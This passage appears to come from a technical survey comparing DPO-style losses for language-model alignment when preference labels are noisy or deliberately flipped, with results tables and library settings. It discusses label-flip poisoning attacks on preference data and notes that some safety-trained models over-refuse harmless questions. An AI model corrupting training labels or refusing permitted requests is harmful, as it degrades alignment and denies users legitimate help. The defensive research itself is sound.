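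In the experiments, the researchers used a logistic model to assign each training pair a flip probability, then flipped the labels of pairs whose probability exceeded 0.8. With 40% of labels flipped, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with FA-DPO correctly ranked 98.8% of held-out pairs from a cleaned version of the helpful-harmless data, compared with 62.0% for ROPO and 58.6% for DPO. On UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.9% with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO.

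The experiment's design explains much of these gaps. The flips followed a pattern of the same mathematical form as the one FA-DPO fits, and they closely tracked response length. The experiment also flipped every pair selected for flipping, whereas the proofs for symmetric losses and rDPO require a flip rate below one half, so the failure of those methods is unsurprising. On the original UltraFeedback labels, which had no planted pattern, FA-DPO improved the Pythia model's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was about 67%, the same as DPO's.

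### Correct labels that contradict the model

A label can contradict the model and still be right. Suppose that longer answers win in most pairs, and the model comes to favour length. A pair in which the short answer is truly better then has a negative margin, like a flipped pair. It is also one of the most useful pairs in the dataset, because it could teach the model that length is not what matters. DPO gives such pairs extra weight, while the sigmoid loss gives them almost none. If a single margin could move freely under plain gradient descent, climbing from −5 to 0 would take about 26 times as long under the sigmoid loss as under DPO, and climbing from −10 to 0 about 2,000 times as long. Meanwhile, the pairs in which the longer answer wins can go on reinforcing the model's mistake.

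All pairs start at a margin of 0, where these losses weight them equally, and this offers some protection against discounting correct labels. The first updates follow the majority label among similar pairs, and randomly flipped labels are in the minority. But when annotators share a bias, their wrong labels can outnumber the correct ones on a whole class of prompts. The loss then discounts the correctly labeled pairs, so they do less to correct the bias.

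Keeping some of the DPO loss in the mixture, as ROPO does, prevents the weight from vanishing. With ten parts sigmoid loss to one part DPO, a pair with a margin of −5 keeps about a third of its starting weight, compared with less than 3% under the sigmoid loss alone. Raising β′ in Dr. DPO has a similar effect. Both adjustments restore weight to pairs with flipped labels as well as to those with correct but surprising labels, because two pairs with the same margin always get the same weight.

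Separating them requires evidence beyond the pair's margin, such as RE-PO's annotator records, which can make a large difference. At a margin of −5, a label from someone with an estimated reliability of 0.99 has a gradient weight of 0.39, about 45 times that of a label from someone at 0.7. But RE-PO computes those reliabilities from the policy's predictions, so if the policy has learned to favour longer responses, the annotators who most often resist that bias receive lower reliability estimates.

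The sigmoid loss and Dr. DPO both beat DPO on the original labels, which suggests that the discount usually helps more than it hurts. They would be unlikely to beat it if they discarded much useful information. Averages over a whole test set could still hide worse performance on rare kinds of prompts, where correct labels are most likely to look wrong.

An ablation of FA-DPO comes closest to testing whether early errors reinforce themselves. The full method first trains the flip model in a warm-up phase, before the two models start to update in turn. With 20% of labels flipped in the cleaned helpful-harmless data, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it, depending on how often the two models alternated. Plain DPO scored 83.5% at the same flip rate, so FA-DPO lost nearly all of its advantage when it started without a good estimate of which labels were flipped.

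## Training against the worst case: distributionally robust DPO

The sigmoid loss and Dr. DPO protect against wrong labels by giving less weight to pairs that the model fits badly. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), in its usual form, gives those pairs more weight, because the people who use a model may differ from the people whose preferences trained it. If one training pair in twenty comes from a group that later makes up half the users, a model that does well on average over the training pairs may serve that group badly.

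DRO replaces the average loss with a worst case. The designer chooses a way of measuring the distance between two distributions and a radius ρ, and training looks for the model that minimizes

the largest average of L(m) under any distribution within distance ρ of the data.

DRO is usually described as a game in which an adversary changes the data as harmfully as the radius ρ permits and the model must still do well. With ρ = 0, the adversary can change nothing and the problem is ordinary DPO. The distance determines what the adversary may change, and different choices can produce losses that behave in opposite ways. DRO amplifies flipped labels when the adversary may reweight whole examples, but gives a loss closely related to label smoothing when the adversary may change only the labels.

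### Reweighting whole examples

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed two versions, KLDPO and WDPO. KLDPO uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here between two distributions of preference pairs and not between two language models. Any distribution within a finite divergence of the dataset contains the same pairs in different proportions, so the adversary can only reweight them. The worst reweighting gives each pair a weight proportional to

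exp(L(m)/τ),

where a smaller τ corresponds to a larger radius. The algorithm computes these weights for each batch and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This amounts to minimizing τ log(average of exp(L(m)/τ)). The Dr. DPO formula differs only in its minus signs, which turn the worst case into a favourable one.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses the total-variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. Within a batch, the adversary moves a share ρ of the weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss.

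A batch of three pairs shows the difference. The model's preference strongly matches the label for pair A, is neutral for pair B and is the opposite of the label for pair C. The last four columns give each pair's share of the total gradient weight.

| Pair | Margin | Loss | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 1 | Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.05 | 3% | 0.2% | 1% | 13% |
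| B | 0 | 0.69 | 33% | 5% | 24% | 73% |
| C | −3 | 3.05 | 64% | 95% | 75% | 13% |

If pair C comes from a user with uncommon tastes, KLDPO gives that user the influence DRO is meant to provide. But if somebody clicked the wrong button, KLDPO weights the pair the same way, and 95% of the update follows a mistake.

At τ = 1 the weight exp(L(m)) equals 1/σ(m), the reciprocal of Dr. DPO's multiplier. The gradient weight is then proportional to exp(−m), as in the exponential loss of the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, which is well known to be sensitive to mislabelled examples. A flipped pair at a margin of −5 gets 22,000 times the weight of a correct pair at +5, compared with 148 times under DPO.

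When a pair has many conflicting labels, KLDPO also shrinks the optimal margin to τ/(1 + τ) times DPO's. In the earlier example, where 90% of people prefer response A and 20% of labels are flipped, the correct margin is 2.20, but DPO reaches 1.05 and KLDPO at τ = 1 reaches only 0.52. KLDPO therefore makes the bias from flips worse. It also does not address memorization of individual pairs, because the margin for a pair with a single label still has no upper limit.

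Xu and colleagues used values of τ much smaller than 1. At τ = 0.005, their setting for the larger models, a pair gets 22,000 times the weight of another whose loss is 0.05 lower. They trained these models with β = 0.01, which keeps differences in loss small, but a difference of 0.05 still corresponds to a log-ratio gap of only about 10 nats near the start of training. Many updates must therefore have come from a handful of pairs in a batch of 128.

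### Moving the prompts and responses

Reweighting cannot prepare a model for prompts unlike any in the dataset. The Wasserstein distance allows for them, because it measures how far examples have to move, and a distribution of slightly altered examples lies close to the original. WDPO is DRO with this distance. Finding the worst alteration of every example would be far too slow for a language model, so Xu and colleagues use an approximation that holds for small radii. It adds to the DPO loss a penalty on how quickly the loss changes when the input changes:

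average of L(m) + ρ₀ × √(average of ‖∇L‖²).

This gradient is with respect to the text, not the model's parameters. Because tokens are discrete, the algorithm differentiates with respect to their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. In distributed training, each processor handles only a few pairs at a time, which makes the square root of the average squared gradient noisy. The implementation therefore drops the root and penalizes each pair's squared gradient separately. Xu and colleagues justify this as an upper bound on the original penalty, but the bound holds only if the average squared gradient exceeds 1.

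The penalty for one pair works out as

ρ₀ σ(−m)² ‖∇m‖².

The gradient penalty in WDPO is meant to make the margin less sensitive to small changes in the input. Training can also lower the penalty by widening the margin, since σ(−m) shrinks as m grows. WDPO therefore has no target margin, and for a given sensitivity it pushes pairs apart slightly harder than DPO does. The practical algorithm never alters the labels, so flipped labels stay flipped, though the loss around them is smoother.

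### What the guarantees cover

For log-linear policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters learned from n pairs approach those of the best robust policy at a rate of n^(−1/4). Their rate for plain DPO is n^(−1/2). If these bounds are tight, halving the error in the parameters takes 16 times as many pairs with the robust losses and 4 times as many with DPO. The bounds may not be tight, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether the robust losses can achieve a faster rate. The bound for KLDPO also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

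The theorem holds only if every distribution within the radius covers all the policy's features. This rules out a large radius, which would include distributions concentrated on a few pairs. The theorem also applies to the exact worst-case problem, not to the approximations that the algorithms use. Most importantly, it compares the learned policy with the ideal robust one, and does not show that either will do better than DPO on the population that eventually uses the model.

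Mandal and colleagues show that, for log-linear policies, their version of DPO comes within e of the lowest possible worst-case loss after a number of steps proportional to 1/e², each with a batch of roughly 1/e² pairs. The batches have to be large because the worst case within a small batch is a biased estimate of the worst case in the whole dataset.

### Results on changed populations

In their most direct test, Xu and colleagues changed the preferences between training and evaluation. They trained GPT-2 on preferences that favoured text expressing fear, with a weight of only 0.1 on anger, then evaluated it on mixtures that gave anger more weight. DPO did best when the evaluation resembled the training data and deteriorated as the weight on anger increased, while the performance of WDPO and KLDPO barely changed. All three methods trained for 40 passes over the data, enough for DPO to memorize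 many labels, so overfitting may explain part of its decline.

In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B learned from an equal mixture of two quality scores, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust losses beat DPO on all five evaluation scores, three of which were absent from training.

Their largest gains were on general benchmarks, after training on pairs that a reward model had selected as the best and worst of ten responses. For Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO at τ = 0.005 scored 0.72 on instruction following, compared with 0.62 for DPO, and 0.24 on mathematics, compared with 0.03. On multistep reasoning, KLDPO scored lower than DPO, 0.34 to 0.44. DPO's mathematics score looks like the result of a failed run. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same model with DPO on pairs scored by the same reward model, though with different training data, and report 19.5% on mathematics and 75.4% on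 instruction following. Those scores are close to KLDPO's, so most of its apparent gain may come from a weak baseline.

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection, then tested it on held-out pairs from that collection and on pairs from two other sources. The table gives the scores, with the same loss at several radii.

| Radius ρ | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
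|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The steadiest improvement is in the first column, where the population did not change. DRO gives no reason to expect this, because a policy that minimizes the worst-case loss cannot have a lower average loss on the original distribution than one that minimizes that average directly. But accuracy counts how many pairs the model orders correctly, so concentrating on misordered pairs can raise it even when the average loss gets worse. Surprisingly, training works even at ρ = 1, where the set contains every distribution and each update follows the single highest-loss pair in its batch.

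DRO did not work for separate reward models. With the same training data, their average accuracy on the RewardBench test set was 72.3% without DRO, 72.9% at ρ = 0.2, 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1, which is worse than guessing. The gain at ρ = 0.2 is about the size of the standard errors.

A later test of WDPO gave mixed results. Jian and Yang found that, with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, WDPO averaged 84.0% accuracy on changed preferences, compared with 82.9% for DPO. With Llama-3.2-1B, it did worse than DPO on every kind of shift they tried.

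### Too cautious and too costly

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object to letting the adversary change everything, because it can then put weight on prompts and responses that hardly ever occur. Training then favors these at the expense of the data the model sees. The resulting problem is also hard to solve, so the practical algorithms depart from the objective they are named after. The collapse of the reward models at a large radius supports the first objection. WDPO supports the second, since it needs two gradient computations per step, and Xu and colleagues left it out of their experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model because of the computation required.

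Their answer is to trust the prompts and responses and treat only the labels as uncertain. Developers choose the prompts and generate the responses, and they can reduce the uncertainty by collecting more of them. But disagreement and inconsistency among annotators persist however much data there is.

This is convincing for noise in the labels but less so for changes in use, because a deployed model receives prompts that its developers did not choose. But DRO over whole examples is poorly suited to the problem that motivated Xu and colleagues. In their fear-and-anger experiment, the prompts came from the same dataset throughout and only the preferences changed, so a set that allows only the labels to vary fits better.

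### When only the label may be wrong

Suppose that the recorded label of each pair is wrong with some probability q, which the adversary may set anywhere between 0 and ρ. The expected loss is

(1 − q) L(m) + q L(−m) = L(m) + qm,

because L(−m) = L(m) + m. If the margin is positive, the adversary does most harm with q = ρ. If it is negative, a flip would bring the label into line with the model and lower the loss, so the adversary leaves the label alone. The worst case is therefore

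L(m) + ρ max(0, m).

This is cDPO's penalty, applied only to positive margins. The gradient weight is σ(−m) − ρ when the margin m is positive and σ(−m) when it is negative. For ρ below one half, the target margin is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), the same as cDPO's with ε = ρ. For larger ρ, the best margin is 0, so the model learns no preference from the pair.

The worst-case reading gives a sound justification for a target margin, but it offers even less protection against flipped labels than cDPO does. At a margin of −5 and a flip rate of 0.1, a mislabelled pair has a weight of 0.893 under cDPO and 0.993 under the worst-case loss, the same as in plain DPO. The adversary can raise the loss only on pairs where the model favours the given label, so training against it makes the model less confident. rDPO uses the same flip rate but rewards wider margins. It assumes that flips are random, so training can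 cancel their average effect. That correction is not possible if flips occur wherever they do most harm, as the worst-case loss assumes.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the derivation to rankings of K responses and splits the robust loss exactly into the ordinary loss and a worst-case loss. The worst ranking is always the reverse of the model's ranking, so finding it only requires sorting the scores. With two responses, the reverse ranking is the label to which the model assigns the lower probability.

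### DPO-PRO and weak preferences

DPO-PRO, the method of Kim and colleagues, starts from a soft label q, an estimate of the share of people who prefer response A. It could come from several annotators' votes, repeated queries to a language model or the scores of a reward model. The adversary may move this share to any p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q),

a limit on the chi-squared divergence between the two. The worst p has a closed form, so the method adds almost no computation. Apart from a cap that keeps p between 0 and 1, the loss becomes

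q L(m) + (1 − q) L(−m) + √(ρ q(1 − q)) · |m|.

The last term penalizes confidence in either direction. The penalty is largest when the labels are evenly split and zero when they all agree. The table compares the best margins for a pair with many labels. The third column shows the margin under cDPO, and the fourth shows it under the previous section's worst-case loss, applied to each label separately.

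| Share preferring A | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.1 | Label worst case, ρ = 0.1 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.42 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 2.10 | 3.14 |
| 100% | no limit | 2.20 | 2.20 | no limit |

DPO-PRO sets the optimal margin to 0 for weak preferences, which at ρ = 0.1 means any share between 35% and 65%. When the share is exactly 100%, it reduces to plain DPO, because an adversary limited in this way cannot move that share. A dataset with one label per pair therefore gets no protection, although this is where memorization is worst. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first. For example, replacing each label with a share of 90% gives a target margin of 1.42 at ρ = 0.1, the same as cDPO with ε = 0.195.

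They tested the method by training Phi-3-mini, a model with about four billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. They took the true preference shares from a reward model and mixed each share with its opposite to simulate a given rate of flips. The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's chosen response.

| Loss | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
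|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

In Kim and colleagues' own figures, DPO and Dr. DPO both beat DPO-PRO on the reward model's measures at 30% noise, although they write that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO and Dr. DPO also beat DPO-PRO when no preferences are flipped.

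DPO-PRO has an advantage when 60% of labels are flipped because it learns nothing from them. Flipping at that rate moves every preference share into the range from 40% to 60%, which lies within the zone that DPO-PRO ignores at ρ = 0.1, so its optimum is the unchanged reference model. This is the right response to these labels, because when more than half are flipped, the majority for every pair favours the worse response, and a model does better the less it learns from them. The result is little evidence of how DPO-PRO performs at noise rates below one half.

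The Dr. DPO baseline is also doubtful. Kim and colleagues print its formula with the same signs as KLDPO, so it gives more weight to high-loss pairs. If the experiments used that formula, the paper contains no test against the actual Dr. DPO.

A second experiment had Llama-3-8B write reward functions for a maternal health programme in India, which must choose which mothers receive a limited number of phone calls. Requests such as favouring young and low-income mothers can be read in several ways, and a language model judged each pair of candidate functions ten times to estimate the preference share. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% of the preferences flipped, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Worse labels may hurt DPO-PRO less than DPO, but there is no reason for them to raise its win rate by 29 points. The comparison probably has too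 much random variation to rank the methods.

### TPO: three levels of worst case

Jian and Yang combine the approaches by giving the adversary three separate radii. At the top level, it may change the proportions of groups of users or topics, as in the earlier method group robust preference optimization. Within each group it may shift the prompts, and for each pair it may flip the label with limited probability. Each training step searches for the most harmful small change to the prompt embeddings, raises the weight of the groups with the highest losses, and then updates the policy.

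The label part is the loss L(m) + ρ max(0, m) derived above. Jian and Yang obtain it from the Wasserstein distance by setting the transport cost of flipping a label to 1, which makes the distance equal to the probability of a flip. They also prove that the target margin is finite and falls as ρ rises. Their guarantee for the full method has the same fourth-root rate as Xu and colleagues' guarantee, but in the size of the smallest group instead of the size of the whole dataset, so a rare group can weaken the guarantee for the entire estimate.

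Their main experiment used the same emotion dataset as Xu and colleagues, with four kinds of shift: new group proportions, synonyms in the prompts, changed preferences and all three together. Results for the Qwen model under changed preferences show how much each part contributed. "Worst group" is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

| Loss | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.9% | 78.2% |
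| TPO, label part only | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| WDPO | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| TPO, prompt part only | 85.0% | 83.0% |
| TPO, all parts | 85.4% | 82.3% |

The part designed for changed preferences added 0.4 points to the average, while the part designed for changed prompts added 2.1. Perturbing the embeddings seems to act as a regularizer regardless of the kind of shift. Full TPO had the best average accuracy on both models and under every shift.

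On general benchmarks, the label part made little consistent difference. Llama-3.1-8B scored 75.4% on instruction following with DPO. With TPO, it scored 77.6% at a label radius of zero, 79.6% at 0.005 and 77.5% at 0.01. The two nonzero radii set target margins of 5.3 and 4.6, which training may rarely reach in a single pass through the data. Below the target, the label penalty lowers a gradient weight by at most 0.01, which seems too little to cause a two-point rise that disappears at the larger radius.

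Jian and Yang also flipped training labels and tested the models on clean ones. When the flips were random, rDPO did best, as its derivation predicts, while TPO generally beat DPO and roughly matched Dr. DPO. In a second test, an attacker flipped the labels of the pairs in which one response was most clearly better. Dr. DPO did well when the attacker flipped few labels, but TPO overtook all the other methods at higher rates. Jian and Yang suggest that TPO's penalty on large margins limits overconfidence. Dr. DPO may suffer because it down-weights the correctly labeled pairs once most of the clearest examples are mislabeled.

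cDPO would have been the natural comparison, since it has the same target margin and differs only when the model contradicts the label. Neither Jian and Yang nor Kim and colleagues included it, so it is still unclear whether the one-sided charge works any better than ordinary label smoothing.

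## How the losses compare when labels are flipped on purpose

Nearly every loss described so far did well in the paper that introduced it. Studies by other teams that use it as a baseline are a fairer test, although most of these teams are also promoting a new method. They usually flip a known share of the training labels at random, often up to 30% or 40%, and test the model on clean data. Whether such rates are realistic depends on how many labels were wrong before any were flipped.

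### How many labels are wrong

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) puts the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%. One of its sources, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), has a table of noise rates from earlier work, which gives 19% to 37% for human annotators, 15% to about 41% for language models acting as annotators, and 21% to 37% for reward models.

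These figures are rates of disagreement between two judgements, not error rates. The human figure comes from a study of MT-bench by Zheng and colleagues, in which two raters agreed 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them. The figure for language models and reward models is the share of human labels that the model failed to match, so it includes both the model's mistakes and the annotators'.

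The disagreement rate between raters usually overstates the flip rate. If every pair has one right answer and raters err independently with probability ε, two raters disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 19% then implies a flip rate of about 11%. Raters can also disagree without either making a mistake. When 80% of people prefer response A, two careful raters disagree 32% of the time. Shared mistakes have the opposite effect, because raters who make the same mistake agree.

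Gao and colleagues also measured how label noise affects DPO. Their language model had 770 million parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They used a larger reward model to label pairs of summaries or chatbot answers, treated those labels as correct, and then corrupted some of them. The win rate was how often that reward model scored the trained model's output above the starting model's.

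Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowers the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Liang and colleagues quote the 30-point loss without mentioning that it applies only at high noise rates. The larger losses at high noise rates are consistent with the theory behind rDPO, in which reaching a given accuracy takes four times as many pairs at a flip rate of 45% as at 40%.

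Raising β did not help, and on the summaries it sometimes hurt. This makes sense if the flipped labels had already made the margins too small, since a larger β keeps the model even closer to its starting point.

### CompassDPO

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, compared six losses on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a safety dataset with about 27,000 training pairs. In their setup, the label marks the safer of two responses. They flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels.

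Their own method, CompassDPO, controls the direction and the size of each pair's push. For direction, it mixes the loss for a pair with the loss for the reversed label:

(1 − w) L(m) + w L(−m).

This is cDPO with a separate smoothing level w for each pair. Most pairs get w = 0, and only the few with the most negative margins in a batch get more. The average w in a batch cannot exceed 0.3, and smoothing starts after 30% of training because early margins are unreliable. The gradient weight becomes σ(−m) − w. At a margin of −5, a w of 0.5 roughly halves this weight and a w of 1 almost cancels it, so this control mostly shrinks the gradient from suspect pairs and hardly ever reverses it.

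CompassDPO limits large losses by pulling the highest 30% in each batch down towards the 70th percentile. Liu and colleagues present this as gentler than discarding those pairs. But when a batch's margins are balanced around zero, their formula removes a pair's own gradient once its excess loss reaches about 1.15 times the average excess. CompassDPO therefore discounts contested pairs, as Dr. DPO does.

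The table shows results for Pythia-2.8B. Win rate is how often GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's response safer than the dataset's chosen one. Attack success is the share of test prompts for which a safety classifier judged the model's response unsafe.

| Loss | Win rate, no flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | Attack success, no flips | Attack success, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
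| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.2% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

Dr. DPO and CompassDPO are far ahead of DPO, but most of their lead exists before any labels are flipped. On clean labels, their win rates are 13 and 16 points higher than DPO's, respectively. With 30% of labels flipped, the leads are 11 and 13 points. On attack success, Dr. DPO's lead shrank from 40 to 37 points, while CompassDPO's grew from 44 to 47.

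DPO also had little improvement to lose, since training on the original labels raised the win rate only four points above the untrained model's 40.2%. Every method trained for one pass with the same β and learning rate, which may have been too little training for the weaker four. Llama-3-8B learned more in one pass. Without added flips, its win rate was 59.5% with cDPO, 69.2% with DPO and 82.1% with rDPO. The losses rank in the same order by how strongly they push the two responses in a pair apart.

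Pushing harder may raise scores on this test simply because a model that refuses more requests gives fewer unsafe answers. Llama-3.2-3B refused harmless but tricky questions more often when trained with Dr. DPO or CompassDPO than with DPO. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model on helpfulness labels, the two methods beat DPO by about 3 points, compared with 10 and 12 on safety.

The rDPO results are also hard to interpret because the paper uses each baseline's recommended settings but does not state ε. If ε was 0.1 throughout, rDPO corrected for too few flips in the 20% and 30% runs.

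### Where the rankings disagree

Luo and colleagues gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, for two passes with three random seeds. A reward model then compared its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels, so a 50% win rate means the two scored equally well.

| Loss | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
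|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The first three rows are in the order the derivations predict. Random flips already smooth the labels, cDPO smooths them again, and rDPO undoes the smoothing. The gaps are also larger than the variation between seeds, where the standard deviation was at most 1.8 points for these losses.

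After a single pass, however, the three losses had almost the same score, between 29.3% and 30.4%. At a margin of zero, they differ only in the scale of their gradients, and the Adam optimizer largely cancels that difference. Their results can therefore differ only once the margins have grown. This may be why cDPO and rDPO had similar win rates on Pythia, which barely improved in training, but very different ones on Llama-3-8B.

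The methods in the last two rows adjust each pair separately. PLC-DPO blends every label with its reverse according to the margin. RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, leaves a pair at full weight unless the model's ranking contradicts its label. Both beat DPO trained on clean labels at every flip rate, but finding the flipped labels can explain only part of this, because both also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. RW-DPO also reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones.

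Dr. DPO's large lead in the CompassDPO study did not recur in Kim and colleagues' test of DPO-PRO. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Dr. DPO beat DPO by 1.1 points with no labels flipped and by 2.7 points with 30% flipped, but trailed DPO by 1.5 points with 60% flipped. The two studies trained different models on different data. Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, which is not a safety dataset.

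cDPO's rank also varies. With 30% of labels flipped, its win rate was 0.9 points above DPO's in the CompassDPO study and 4.6 points below it in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. The CompassDPO result is weak evidence for cDPO, because the lead is small and cDPO's attack success rate was about two points worse than DPO's.

### Choosing a loss and a flip rate in TRL

In TRL, Hugging Face's training library, "loss_type" selects the loss and "label_smoothing" sets ε. The default, "sigmoid", is the ordinary logistic DPO loss, not the symmetric sigmoid loss. The options "hinge" and "ipo" select the losses with target margins, and "robust" selects rDPO. Dr. DPO is not one of the available loss types.

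The August 2026 manual describes label smoothing only for rDPO and for EXO, an unrelated loss that needs a small positive smoothing value. It no longer mentions cDPO, so anyone who wants cDPO should check how their installed version treats the setting under the default loss. Hugging Face's general trainer has a similarly named option, "label_smoothing_factor", which is unrelated to preference labels.

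The same ε has opposite effects in the two losses, because cDPO uses it to treat the labels as less certain, while rDPO uses it to correct for the uncertainty that flips have added. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, cDPO scored 5.5 points lower than rDPO at a flip rate of 10% and about 10 points lower at the higher rates.

The manual gives 0.1 as a typical value for rDPO, following Chowdhury and colleagues. A developer can check this against the data by having two people label the same sample of pairs. If they disagree on a share d of it and flips are uniform and independent, the flip rate cannot be higher than

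(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

Differences in taste also add to the disagreement, so the true rate may be well below this limit. Setting ε below the limit is safer for rDPO, because overestimating it can make the best margin infinite.

In simulations by Luo and colleagues, correcting for label flips that were not there made the estimates less accurate. They fitted a simple linear preference model to labels without flips. The relative error in its parameters was 0.16 for DPO, 0.31 for the exact loss under flip noise and 0.45 for rDPO, when the last two assumed a positive flip rate.

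The number of passes over the data deserves as much attention as ε. TRL defaults to three, which gives a model more time to memorize individual labels, and rDPO keeps increasing the margin on every pair throughout training. Even with plain DPO, Liu and colleagues found that over three passes a small share of pairs came to dominate each update, while accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or fell. A developer more worried about memorization than flipped labels has a reason to prefer cDPO or IPO, because their target margins are finite.

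### What random flips leave out

Random flips affect easy and hard pairs equally often, whereas people make more mistakes when two answers are close. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with 95% of people preferring A and 5% of labels flipped, and the other half are hard, with 60% preferring A and 35% of labels flipped. The average flip rate is 20%, but rDPO with ε = 0.2 gets both halves wrong, even with unlimited labels. It gives the easy pairs an infinite margin instead of the correct 2.94, and the hard pairs a margin of 0.20 instead of 0.41. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates ε for each pair instead of using a single rate.

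Errors on hard pairs are also the most difficult to find. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest error rate any test could achieve in telling a flipped label from a correct one, given a single label and the true difference in reward, d. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, that rate is 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 27% at a difference of 1 and 12% at a difference of 2.

Dropping hard pairs may be more practical than correcting them. Gao and colleagues found that noise concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as random flips at the same rate, but was easier to reduce by filtering. Removing every pair on which their reward model was less than 80% confident consistently improved the results, although it discarded more than half the data. The same filter did not help with random flips, which were just as common among the pairs it kept. However, the filter used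 the reward model that determined the correct labels in their experiment, and a developer with real data would have only an imperfect substitute.

Labeling errors can also depend on a feature of the responses, such as length. If annotators tend to choose the longer answer when it is worse, their mistakes push the model toward longer answers and do not average out. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that rDPO's correction is unbiased only when flips are independent and equally likely in both directions. Dr. DPO may also fail, because it can give less weight to correct labels that contradict the attacker's labels.

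In their simulations, Luo and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by measuring the angle between the learned and true parameters, which shows whether a model values each feature in the right proportion. With random flips, rDPO cut DPO's relative error from 0.63 to 0.41, but the angle was 0.38 radians for both, so the correction restored the strength of the preferences without changing their direction. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the angle rose to 0.59 for both losses. RW-DPO was only slightly better at 0.57, while a model fitted to the correct labels reached 0.15.

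## Overoptimization measured under logistic, hinge and squared losses

Experiments with flipped labels usually compare finished models at a single value of β, which cannot reveal overoptimization. Detecting it requires tracking quality and KL together, as Rafailov and colleagues did in 2024 for DPO's logistic loss, SLiC's hinge loss and IPO's squared loss. Their study comes closest to directly testing whether a target margin protects quality, but it omits cDPO, rDPO and every other loss designed for wrong labels.

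### The 2024 experiment

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They first trained each model on the task with ordinary fine-tuning, then for one pass through about 92,000 preference pairs. For each loss, they used seven values of β to cover a range of KL budgets from tight to wide. Each trained model summarized 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those in the dataset.

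With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Most runs with wide KL budgets peaked after about a quarter of the pass, while KL kept rising. At 128 pairs per update, that is about 180 updates. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150, so the best models had trained at the full rate for only about 30 updates. Studies of robust losses often evaluate models only after one to three full passes, so at a small β they may be comparing models that are already past their peak.

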